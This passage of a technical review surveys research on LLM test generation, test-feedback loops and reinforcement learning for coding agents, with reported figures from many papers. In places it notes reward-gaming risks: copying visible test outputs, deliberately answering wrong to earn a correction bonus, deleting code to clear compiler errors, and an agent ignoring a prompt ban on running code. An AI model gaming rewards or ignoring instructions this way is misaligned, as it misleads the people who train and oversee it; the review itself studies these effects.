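A loop can revise the tests instead of the program. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, examined this approach on programming-contest problems with two small Qwen models. For each problem, they had programs that the contest judge had accepted and programs it had rejected. A good test is one that the accepted programs pass and the rejected ones fail.

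The models were poor at working out expected outputs. On one set of 114 problems, the smaller model's expected output matched that of three accepted programs 28% of the time, and the larger model's did 50% of the time. These figures cover only inputs on which the three programs agreed.

A test's expected output can come from running one accepted program on the input, instead of from the model. This corrects wrong outputs but not invalid inputs. For example, if a problem specifies a list of at least one number, a test with an empty list has no right answer. The accepted program might return 0 where many others crash, and the test would then seem to expose many bugs.

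With this shortcut, Liang and colleagues altered the model's inputs to make six more candidate tests per problem. The altered tests seemed to increase the share of faulty programs caught, by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. They then ran the selected tests on the other accepted programs and removed every test on which any of those programs crashed or gave a different output. After this, the share caught changed by between −1.5 and +2.2 points.

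Two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed a sample of the removed inputs without knowing where the inputs came from. Liang and colleagues estimate from these reviews that about 94% of the removed inputs were invalid and 4% were valid, so disagreement between accepted programs is good evidence of a bad test, but not proof. Comparing only two accepted programs exposed most of the false gain.

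With the same total number of candidates, entirely new tests from the model caught 6 to 19 percentage points more of the faulty programs than altered versions of the old tests. Similarly, small models do better with fresh attempts than with repair.

Liang and colleagues also ran a three-round loop in which they told the model which faulty programs each of its earlier tests had caught. A placebo version kept the same layout and similar counts but scrambled which test had caught which program. On a held-out set of problems, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points for one model and 0.3 for the other. The 2.0-point advantage disappeared when they compared equal numbers of usable tests. The placebo loop itself did 11.4 points worse than independent requests with one model and 4.5 points better with the other. Without the placebo, they would have attributed to feedback an effect that came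 mostly from the format of the loop.

### Giving the tests to a separate agent

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, try to keep a misunderstanding in the repair from spreading to the test. Their system for repository work divides the job between two agents:

1. A Test agent reads the bug report and the unrepaired code, and writes a test for the behaviour that the report asks for. It never sees the repair.
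2. Ordinary software runs the test on the unrepaired code, where it ought to fail because the bug is still there. If the test passes or cannot run, the Test agent tries again, with up to five submissions in all.
3. A Repair agent writes a patch. The software runs the test on the patched code, and the Repair agent cannot change the test.
4. If the test passes, the loop ends and the system submits the patch. If it fails, the Repair agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times. It can also submit a patch that fails if it thinks the test is wrong.

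If the Test agent never produces a test that fails on the unrepaired code, the system submits the first patch without revision. The check in step 2 removes tests that pass on that code, but it can still keep a test that requires the wrong behaviour.

In one successful case, the first patch for a bug in the web framework Django skipped a required type check when an argument was an empty list. The Test agent had included an empty list in its test, and the second patch fixed the omission.

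The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. In the last row, the feedback came from the benchmark's hidden tests.

| Source of the tests | GPT-5.6 on Verified | GPT-5.6 on Pro | Qwen3.5 35B on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first patch only) | 81.5% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| The same model as Test agent | 85.7% | 62.3% | 57.3% |
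| GPT-5.6 as Test agent | As above | As above | 65.3% |
| The benchmark | 89.7% | 73.4% | 69.4% |

Qwen did worse with tests from its own Test agent than with no tests, even though the Test and Repair agents worked separately. Keeping them separate prevents the Repair agent from tailoring the test to its patch, but two copies of a model can still misread a bug report in the same way. A model that is weak at writing tests also makes other mistakes in them.

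Tao and colleagues counted a test as valid if it failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the benchmark's reference repair. By this measure, 87.8% of GPT-5.6's tests were valid, compared with 22.2% of Qwen's. Training raised Qwen's share to 62.2%, and with these better tests the original Repair agent solved 64.1% of the tasks. Tests therefore seem to start helping this agent when somewhere between 22% and 62% of them are valid. When they trained the Repair agent as well, the system solved 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 68.3% for the trained agent's first patches.

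On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's tests added only 0.7 points, while the benchmark's tests added 11.8. This is probably because Pro tasks require more separate changes in behaviour. Pro uses an average of 14.4 tests per task to check the requested change, compared with 3.0 on Verified. The Test agent concentrates on one behaviour, so a patch can pass the agent's test and still leave the rest of the task undone.

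The gains from the benchmark's tests may also be somewhat inflated. OpenAI found that some of these tests check for details that the bug report omits, and their error messages can reveal those details to the agent. The experiment also didn't give the agent without tests an equal budget for fresh attempts, so it doesn't show that testing is the best use of the extra computing.

### Is running code worth the price?

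Coding agents run tests often. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks, ranging from 2.0 to 18.7 across combinations of agent and model. Each run takes time and lengthens the history that the model rereads. The developer must also maintain a working installation of each project.

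To measure how much running a project's code helps, the researchers gave three agents 200 tasks under five conditions, from a ban on running it to unlimited use. Under the ban, the agents could still read and edit files and try simple Python commands. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied the narrower effect of writing new test files. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they asked two models to write new test files and two others not to, and compared the results with earlier runs under the normal prompt.

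| Model (and agent) | Change from normal use | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | No running of project code | 131 → 127 of 200 | 56% to 62% fewer |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex) | No running of project code | 148 → 147 of 200 | 1% to 14% fewer |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (OpenCode) | No running of project code | 20 → 20 of 200 | 26% to 68% fewer |
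| GPT-5.2 (mini-SWE-agent) | Write new test files | 359 → 359 of 500 | 9% more input |
| Gemini 3 Pro (mini-SWE-agent) | Write new test files | 371 → 366 of 500 | 4% less input |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (mini-SWE-agent) | Write no new test files | 317 → 304 of 500 | 49% less input |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner (mini-SWE-agent) | Write no new test files | 300 → 291 of 500 | 33% less input |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant, but the true differences may not be zero. Kimi's result is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, and DeepSeek's with a loss of up to 5.8. In the first experiment, only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 points. The ban was at first only an instruction in the prompt, and Claude Code sometimes ignored it. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands, Claude Code solved 63 of 100 tasks on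 Verified, compared with 67 with unlimited use.

The number of tasks solved can also stay the same while results on individual tasks change. When Chen, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs.

One reason for the small effect is that the agents often did well just by reading the code. On the tasks that Claude Code and Codex solved both with and without running code, they edited the right file more than 95% of the time in either condition. On these tasks, only about half of Claude Code's test runs before its first edit produced anything that could help it find the bug.

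The other reason is that tests can pass when the patch is wrong. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks on which an agent tested its patch but failed under both conditions. At least one check passed on 65 of 80 such tasks for Claude Code and on all 52 for Codex, though some of those checks may have covered only part of the task.

Many test files don't report whether the code passed or failed. In Claude Opus 4.5's test files, Chen, Peng and colleagues counted about 20 statements per task that printed a value and about 5 that checked one. The model seems to use these files largely to see what the code does. This can be useful, but the model still has to recognise wrong values itself.

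Extra successes can require many more tokens. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code used about 66,000 tokens per task without running code and 162,000 when running it. If running code did produce the four additional solutions, each took about 4.8 million extra tokens, compared with roughly 100,000 for each task solved without running code. That may be acceptable for an important bug, but it is a poor default for routine ones.

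Test output can also take up prompt space needed for the code. Qwen2.5-Coder's prompt could hold only about 65,000 tokens, and the model did best when limited to one test run, solving 31 of 200 tasks instead of 20. With unlimited runs, it often produced no patch.

Running code is more useful when the agent could not have worked out the result from the source. This is more likely with a test that already exists in the project, or one from a stronger model, than with one the agent writes to confirm its own patch. GPT-5.6 gained 4.2 points on Verified from a test whose author had not seen the patch and which had already failed on the unrepaired code. Lin and colleagues also expect execution to be more useful for making programs faster, which requires timing them, and for finding some security flaws that appear only while a program runs, but their tasks included neither.

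## How are models trained on pass and fail results?

The simplest way to train a model on test results is to collect many attempts, discard those that fail the tests and train the model to imitate the rest. Researchers call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. The attempts can come from the model itself or from a stronger "teacher" model. *Marathoner* (2026) used Kimi K3 as the teacher and ran it on 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. It kept the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test, about a quarter of the total, and trained its own model on them.

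In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the filter contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on recorded runs of a stronger agent and tested the trained model on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing runs | 30.9% |
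| 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs, leaving out harmful steps in the failed ones | 32.2% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger agent, whether or not it succeeded, since training on failed runs also raised the score by more than 21 points. Much of a failed run is sound work. In 20 runs that the researchers checked by hand, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. For the last row, another model labelled the harmful steps, which stayed in the prompt as context, but the student was not trained to produce them. The labelling model caught only 28% of the steps that people had marked as harmful in a sample.

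Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) used no tests in *SERA*. Their teacher model changed a repository and described the change, then tried to reproduce it from the description alone. They compared the two patches line by line and found that the strictness of this check made little difference to the student model. Their 32-billion-parameter model solved up to 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

The filter matters more when a model learns from its own runs, because there is no better model to imitate. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 on five benchmarks before training. Training on a filtered set of its own runs raised this to 0.421, while training on unfiltered runs lowered it to 0.205. The model must have learned bad habits from some of the unfiltered runs, because a lack of new information can't explain so large a fall.

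### Learning from failures as well

Rejection sampling normally ignores failed attempts and treats all passing ones alike. Reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely, and it collects new attempts as the model changes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. With test results as the reward, it works as follows:

1. Have the current model attempt the same task several times, say eight.
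2. Run the tests. Give each attempt i a reward rᵢ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group by computing the attempt's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where std is the standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.
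5. Repeat with new attempts from the updated model.

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. These eight values sum to zero before rounding, so the update shifts probability from failures to successes.

PPO, the older method that GRPO modifies, trains a second model to predict the expected reward. This second model is usually about as large as the language model itself, so GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group's average reward instead.

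GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, the token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

to the quantity that training maximises, where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the optimiser gains nothing more from a token in a passing attempt once it is 20% more likely than before. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

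In the DeepSeekMath experiments, fine-tuning on newly generated correct answers eventually beat fine-tuning on answers collected once at the start. GRPO, which used rewards from a learned model rather than directly from the answer key, beat both. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### Difficulty and long runs

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups, compared with 10% for a model that solves it 25% of the time. A pass gets a larger advantage when passes are rare. A single pass among eight gets +2.65, whereas each of four passes gets +1.

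Developers therefore choose tasks that the model solves some of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a rule from DAPO, a GRPO variant, to keep only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. This saves computation, but *FailForge* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from tasks it always fails.

Adding easier tasks to the training data can help a model learn tasks it always fails. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested this on a graph-search task the model had never solved. Methods that encourage varied attempts, assign credit to individual steps or reshape the reward did not help. Adding easier versions of the task worked because the model could solve some of them and apply what it learned to the hard ones.

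Long agent runs are also hard to learn from because a single reward at the end gives every token in the run the same advantage. If an agent takes 50 sensible steps to find a bug and then makes one bad edit, the update discourages all 51 steps. If the run passes, the update encourages any mistakes in it too. These errors average out over many runs, since good steps appear more often in runs that pass, but learning is slow and takes a lot of compute.

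### Training a model to use test feedback

An ordinary model may repair code badly because it wasn't trained for a refinement loop. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models for such a loop, using problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks.

The model had up to three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, its prompt included the visible test results and its earlier programs. The run ended when a program passed the visible tests or the attempts ran out, and the researchers then ran the final program on the hidden tests as well. The reward was 1 if it passed every test and −1 if it failed any, with a penalty of 0.2 for any response without valid code. The researchers updated the model with PPO.

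The visible tests provided feedback during the loop, and a separate set determined the reward. If the visible tests had also determined the reward, the model could have learned to copy their expected outputs from the feedback into its next program. Using only a few tests during the loop also saved time.

The table compares three independent attempts with three attempts in the loop on 165 test problems. In both cases the model could submit only one of its programs.

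| Model | Three independent attempts | Three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| The same after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| The same after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, feedback gave little or no advantage over fresh attempts, as in several of the experiments on small models described earlier. After training, feedback gave the smaller model a 6-point advantage and the larger model a 10-point advantage. Some of the improvement carried over to other problems. The larger model's score in the loop rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+.

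The gain from training was smaller when the models generated more programs per problem. With 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, training raised the larger model's score from 50.3% to 54.5% and the smaller one's from 24.8% to 28.7%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that training had made the programs less varied across runs. For a fixed number of programs, the trained models did best with up to five attempts per run, although training had allowed only three.

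To test whether the trained models were using the feedback, the researchers replaced it with the test results of a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The loop still stopped if a program passed the visible tests. The models then repaired far fewer errors, and the success rate of a single run fell, by more as the number of rounds grew. But the chance of at least one success in ten runs fell only slightly. Part of the improvement therefore came from trying something different after a failure, regardless of the feedback. Before training, the models often resubmitted the same program, so training had also reduced anchoring.

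Rejection sampling did not produce the same skill. The researchers fine-tuned both models on successful runs from the original 70B model. On the test problems, the larger model then scored 27.2% and the smaller one 10.0%, both slightly below their starting scores. Reinforcement learning on single attempts raised the larger model's score in the loop somewhat, to 32.9%, so practice at contest problems explains part of its gain.

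### Training self-correction

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called SCoRe to train Gemini models to revise their answers without outside feedback. SCoRe uses an answer key or tests to compute the reward during training, but afterwards the model gets only a prompt saying that there might be an error.

Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections didn't work well because the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and the model made different ones as training changed it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed because a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and then repeating it. The model learned to do that and hardly ever changed an answer.

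SCoRe has two stages. In the first, the model earns reward for its second answer, while a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so it can improve only by revising. In the second stage, both answers earn reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, the second answer earns 3 if it corrects a mistake, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it is still wrong and −2 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

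With this bonus, a model could earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, because a mistake followed by a correction earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn only 2. There is little sign that this happened. First-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH and fell only from 53.7% to 52.4% on HumanEval.

| | Before SCoRe, MATH | After SCoRe, MATH | Before SCoRe, HumanEval | After SCoRe, HumanEval |
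|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Repair rate | 10% | 15% | 17% | 32% |
| Break rate | 30% | 2% | 9% | 6% |

On MATH, the model improved mainly by no longer changing right answers to wrong ones. The break-even accuracy, above which a revision does more harm than good, rose from about 24% to 86%. On HumanEval, the repair rate nearly doubled, which supports Liu and Meng's suspicion that better repair requires training. Kumar and colleagues trained the models to make only one revision, so further rounds may help less.

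### Two commercial systems

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained a coding agent based on Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. The agent makes a group of attempts at each task in a copy of the Cursor environment, and it never trains on the same task twice. Harder tasks appear more often later in training. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, on its length and style, and on how the agent behaves. For example, the agent loses reward for creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

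Because the reward has so many small components, Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but one is slightly too long and gets 0.99 instead of 1. The standard GRPO formula gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, more than four times the penalty for failure in the earlier example. Without the division, its advantage is about −0.009.

When a run gets too long for the prompt, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so the agent learns to keep the information it will need later. Cursor also watched for unwanted habits during training. At one point the agent started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

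GitHub Copilot's suggestions for a programmer's next edit are harder to test, because the code is often unfinished. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a reward that combines fixed rules with a score from another language model. If the right response is to suggest nothing, any suggestion gets 0. Otherwise, a suggested edit gets 1 if that model scores it at least 0.8 out of 1 and it passes the rules. One rule is that code that compiled before the edit must still compile afterwards.

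The model makes eight attempts per task, and Microsoft drops tasks that it passes too rarely or too often. The lower limit is between 20% and 50%, depending on the type of task, and the upper limit is between 90% and 95%. The main judge applied 14 criteria and kept missing one kind of badly placed insertion, so Microsoft added a second judge that checked only for this and could veto the reward.

### Learned judges and compiler messages

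A learned judge can also replace tests where tests exist. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a complete agent run and estimate the probability that it solved the task. This reward model can score one passing run above another, whereas a test suite gives every passing run the same reward. The model still depends on tests indirectly, because its training labels came from them.

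On SWE-bench Verified, agents trained with SWE-RM solved 3 percentage points more tasks than those trained on test results. Using SWE-RM to choose one of 32 finished runs for each task also raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

A judge that is good at picking the best run can still be a bad source of reward. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a judge whose selections produced similar gains, 4.7 and 4.5 points. The policy trained with one improved steadily, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. Selection depends only on which run gets the highest score, whereas training uses all the scores. The version that led to the collapse was worse overall at telling successful runs from failed ones, and its estimates of the probability of success were about three times as far off.

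Compilers can provide rewards before the end of a run. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes scoring each step by how it changes the state of the code. (A language server is the program that underlines errors in a code editor.) The reward for a step is

0.5 × (errors removed) + 0.4 × (increase in safety) + 0.1 × (increase in confidence) − 0.5 × (tool failure).

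Safety is a score from 0 to 1 for whether an edit is ready to apply, and confidence is a similar score for whether the agent has found the right place in the code. A step that removes three errors, raises safety from 0 to 1 and raises confidence by 0.24 earns 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

Because the formula rewards changes in the number of errors, the agent can't gain points by creating errors and then fixing them. Adding three errors loses 1.5 points, and removing them earns those points back. However, the agent can also remove errors by deleting unfinished code, so this reward has to supplement a test of the whole task. Zhang presents it as a design with mathematical guarantees, but how much it would improve a trained agent has not yet been shown. Reducing errors to a numerical reward also discards the text of the error messages, which a model could learn from directly.

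### New abilities or better odds?

A higher pass rate after training could mean that the model can solve problems it never could before, or that it more often solves those it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. If training only makes the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, the original model should catch up when k is large.

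*DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported that training made the model's most common answer right more often, but didn't increase the share of problems with at least one right answer. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a larger study in 2025 found the same pattern, and sometimes a decline in that share. This happens because a problem with no correct attempts produces no success to reinforce.

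*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from a similar test that reinforcement learning finds essentially no new solutions. Training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. But the test had only 30 problems, so the fall is a difference of one problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the fall is weak evidence that the model lost an ability.

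Experiments with agents give more favourable results. Cursor found that both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose throughout training. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching for information. Two attempts by the trained agent did better than 16 by the original.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, suggest that whether training enables a model to solve new problems depends on the type of task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a search tool, then gave the original and trained versions 64 attempts at each problem. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, such as the nationality of a film's director, the trained model solved five that the original never did and failed one that the original had solved. The counts were the same on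 100 questions with two independent searches. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, each version solved three that the other did not.

Neither search result is strong evidence on its own, but chance would produce a combined split as uneven as ten to two only about 4% of the time. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations for the same training questions had the opposite effect on the dependent searches, gaining three questions and losing seven.

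A language model gives every possible text some probability, so "never solves" can only mean "doesn't solve within a certain number of attempts". *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and reports that a model trained with a different objective solved three competition problems that neither the original model nor its GRPO-trained version solved. Both of those models gave the successful solutions very low probability. In practice, raising the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in two gives the model a new ability, even if the solution was always possible.

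The clearest case is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used puzzles in a made-up programming language so that the model could not have seen solutions before. In one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Training it using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed, which raised the rate of complete solutions slightly above zero but no further. When they switched back to pass or fail, the success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test problems.

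Together with the experiment on easier tasks, this suggests that training can take a model well beyond its original abilities if it gets help reaching its first few successes. The skills it learns may still be narrow. On separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

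## Can models learn from the text of an error message?

A pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. The environment often returns far more. After a crash, for example, it might return the error (division by zero), the line number and the input that caused the crash.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, propose a way to train a model on the error message itself. Distillation usually trains a small model, the student, to match the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), one model serves as both, and the teacher's only advantage is that its prompt includes the feedback.

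### Rescoring a failed attempt

SDPO works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task, typically eight.
2. Ordinary software runs each attempt against the tests and records the output.
3. The software builds a second prompt from the task and some feedback. This can be the error output or, if another attempt at the same task passed, that successful attempt.
4. The model reads this prompt followed by its original attempt, and computes how likely it would now be to write each token. It writes nothing new.
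5. An update to the weights moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards its predictions with the feedback.

Let x be the task, f the feedback, and y₍<t₎ the part of the attempt before token t. Training minimises

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ),

where π is the model's probability distribution over the next token. The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. Training treats the teacher's distribution as fixed, since the model could otherwise reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

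Each possible next token v then gets its own advantage:

Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(v | x, y₍<t₎) ].

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the task is to return all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that after `range(1, n`, the model gives ` +` a probability of 0.90 and the closing bracket 0.05 without the feedback, and 0.10 and 0.85 with it. The advantage of ` +` is then ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ −2.2, and that of the bracket is ln(0.85/0.05) ≈ +2.8. These probabilities are invented, but the real model's probabilities changed in the same place. At most other positions the feedback changes little, so the advantages are close to zero. GRPO would have discouraged every token in the function equally, including the correct ones.

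The extra computation is one more pass over existing text, which is much faster than generating it. The added time matters more when attempts are short. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, cites a measurement in which a training step took 20.6 seconds with a closely related method and 11.2 seconds with GRPO.

### Gains over GRPO

The main test used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Before training, the model solved 27.9% of them. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated attempts.

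SDPO was apparently trained and scored on the same problems, with half of the scoring tests also providing the feedback. The comparison with GRPO is still fair because GRPO had the same conditions. But SDPO's lead over Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% without this training, is much less meaningful.

Hübotter and colleagues also varied the contents of the teacher's prompt. The table gives the teacher's accuracy before training, when it wrote new programs with the feedback in its prompt, and the student's accuracy within 60 training steps.

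| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model, where one existed | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error output alone added 12 points to the untrained model's score, about as much as GRPO added in 80 steps. The clear advantage over GRPO came from combining error output with successful attempts. Including the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt made the results worse, apparently because the teacher anchored on it. The teacher's new programs produced the same output as the original failure 30% of the time with the failed attempt in the prompt, compared with 10% without it.

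Part of SDPO's gain came from pinpointing the faulty tokens. When the researchers averaged the advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same score, SDPO did worse but still beat GRPO.

On held-out science and tool-use questions, where the only feedback was a successful attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO did much better in chemistry but worse in biology for both models tested. Since there were no error messages, the results support self-distillation in general more than they support learning from error text.

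SDPO's lead over GRPO also depended on model size. With the smallest Qwen3 models, SDPO did only slightly better than GRPO, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse. A weak model is less able to work out from an error message which tokens were wrong. Mixing some of GRPO's advantage estimates into SDPO's helped the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

SDPO can also work on a single problem, changing the model's weights after each batch of failures instead of adding more messages to the prompt. On nine very hard problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for an ordinary loop that kept earlier feedback in its prompt. The average saving was modest. Counting failures as 2,750 attempts, SDPO needed 1,739 per problem and independent attempts needed 2,180. For most of the problems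 in this part of the study, the teacher solved nothing at first even with the feedback, so the teacher can improve the student's predictions before it can write a correct program.

None of these experiments included a placebo condition in which the model received irrelevant feedback. Robert and Qader recommend one for all such studies, partly because even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models.

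### Training on the corrected attempt

A simpler approach is to let the model revise its answer after feedback, then train it to produce the revised answer on its first attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* with Llama 3.1 8B, using critiques from a much larger Qwen model as the feedback.

The update compares the reward for each revision with the average reward for the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are right. Each revision then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO's usual baseline would be the average reward for the revisions themselves. Because all eight revisions are right, every advantage would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

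Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critique of its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows first-attempt accuracy without feedback on three kinds of puzzle and a set of mathematics problems.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix | Shortest Path | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 37.6% |
| GRPO on single attempts | 37.3% | 12.5% | 38.5% | 52.6% |
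| GRPO on attempts and revisions | 35.2% | 95.0% | 38.4% | 52.3% |
| First attempt trained towards the revision | 80.2% | 97.6% | 83.0% | 54.8% |
| Critique prediction added | 88.0% | 97.8% | 90.5% | 56.7% |

Training the model to revise with GRPO did little to improve its first attempts, except on Binary Matrix. The model learned to respond to critiques, which it doesn't have on a first attempt. Both new methods improved first attempts more, especially on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems.

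In a control experiment, the feedback was only whether the previous answer was correct. Training towards the revision worked considerably less well with this feedback, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was nearly 30 times the size of the model it critiqued and may have supplied reasoning that the smaller model lacked, which a compiler's error message doesn't do.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use feedback as an instruction. During training, the prompt contains the task and the feedback an answer received, and the model learns to produce that answer. Afterwards, the developer puts praise in the prompt, and the model produces the kind of answer that earns it. In the ideal case,

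π(answer | task, feedback) ∝ π₀(answer | task) × P(feedback | task, answer),

where π₀ is the original model. If the original model is right 25% of the time, and a reviewer praises 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then answers written under a request for praise are right 0.20/(0.20 + 0.075), or about 73%, of the time. If the reviewer praises half of the wrong answers, the figure drops to 35%.

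A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did learn to follow such requests. On MATH500 it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. The model was then trained further on new answers that had been written under requests for praise and reviewed again. This raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 27.0% before training. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the feedback and supplied GRPO's scores. In a smaller comparison, feedback in the style of an ordinary user gave 32.8%, and that in the style of a professional reviewer gave 35.3%.

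The wording of feedback can have side effects. When Luo and colleagues asked a model for answers that would earn praise mentioning conciseness, it wrote shorter answers. These earned more praise for conciseness, and training on them shortened the next answers further. The researchers had to remove comments about length to keep training stable.

### Can a better teacher make the student worse?

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that an SDPO-style update can lower the student's average reward even when the teacher is better than the student. The proof uses a task with three possible answers, one excellent, one mediocre and one bad. The table illustrates the same idea with invented numbers.

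| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after an SDPO-type step | Student after moving a tenth of the way to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 60% | 8.4% | 10.5% |
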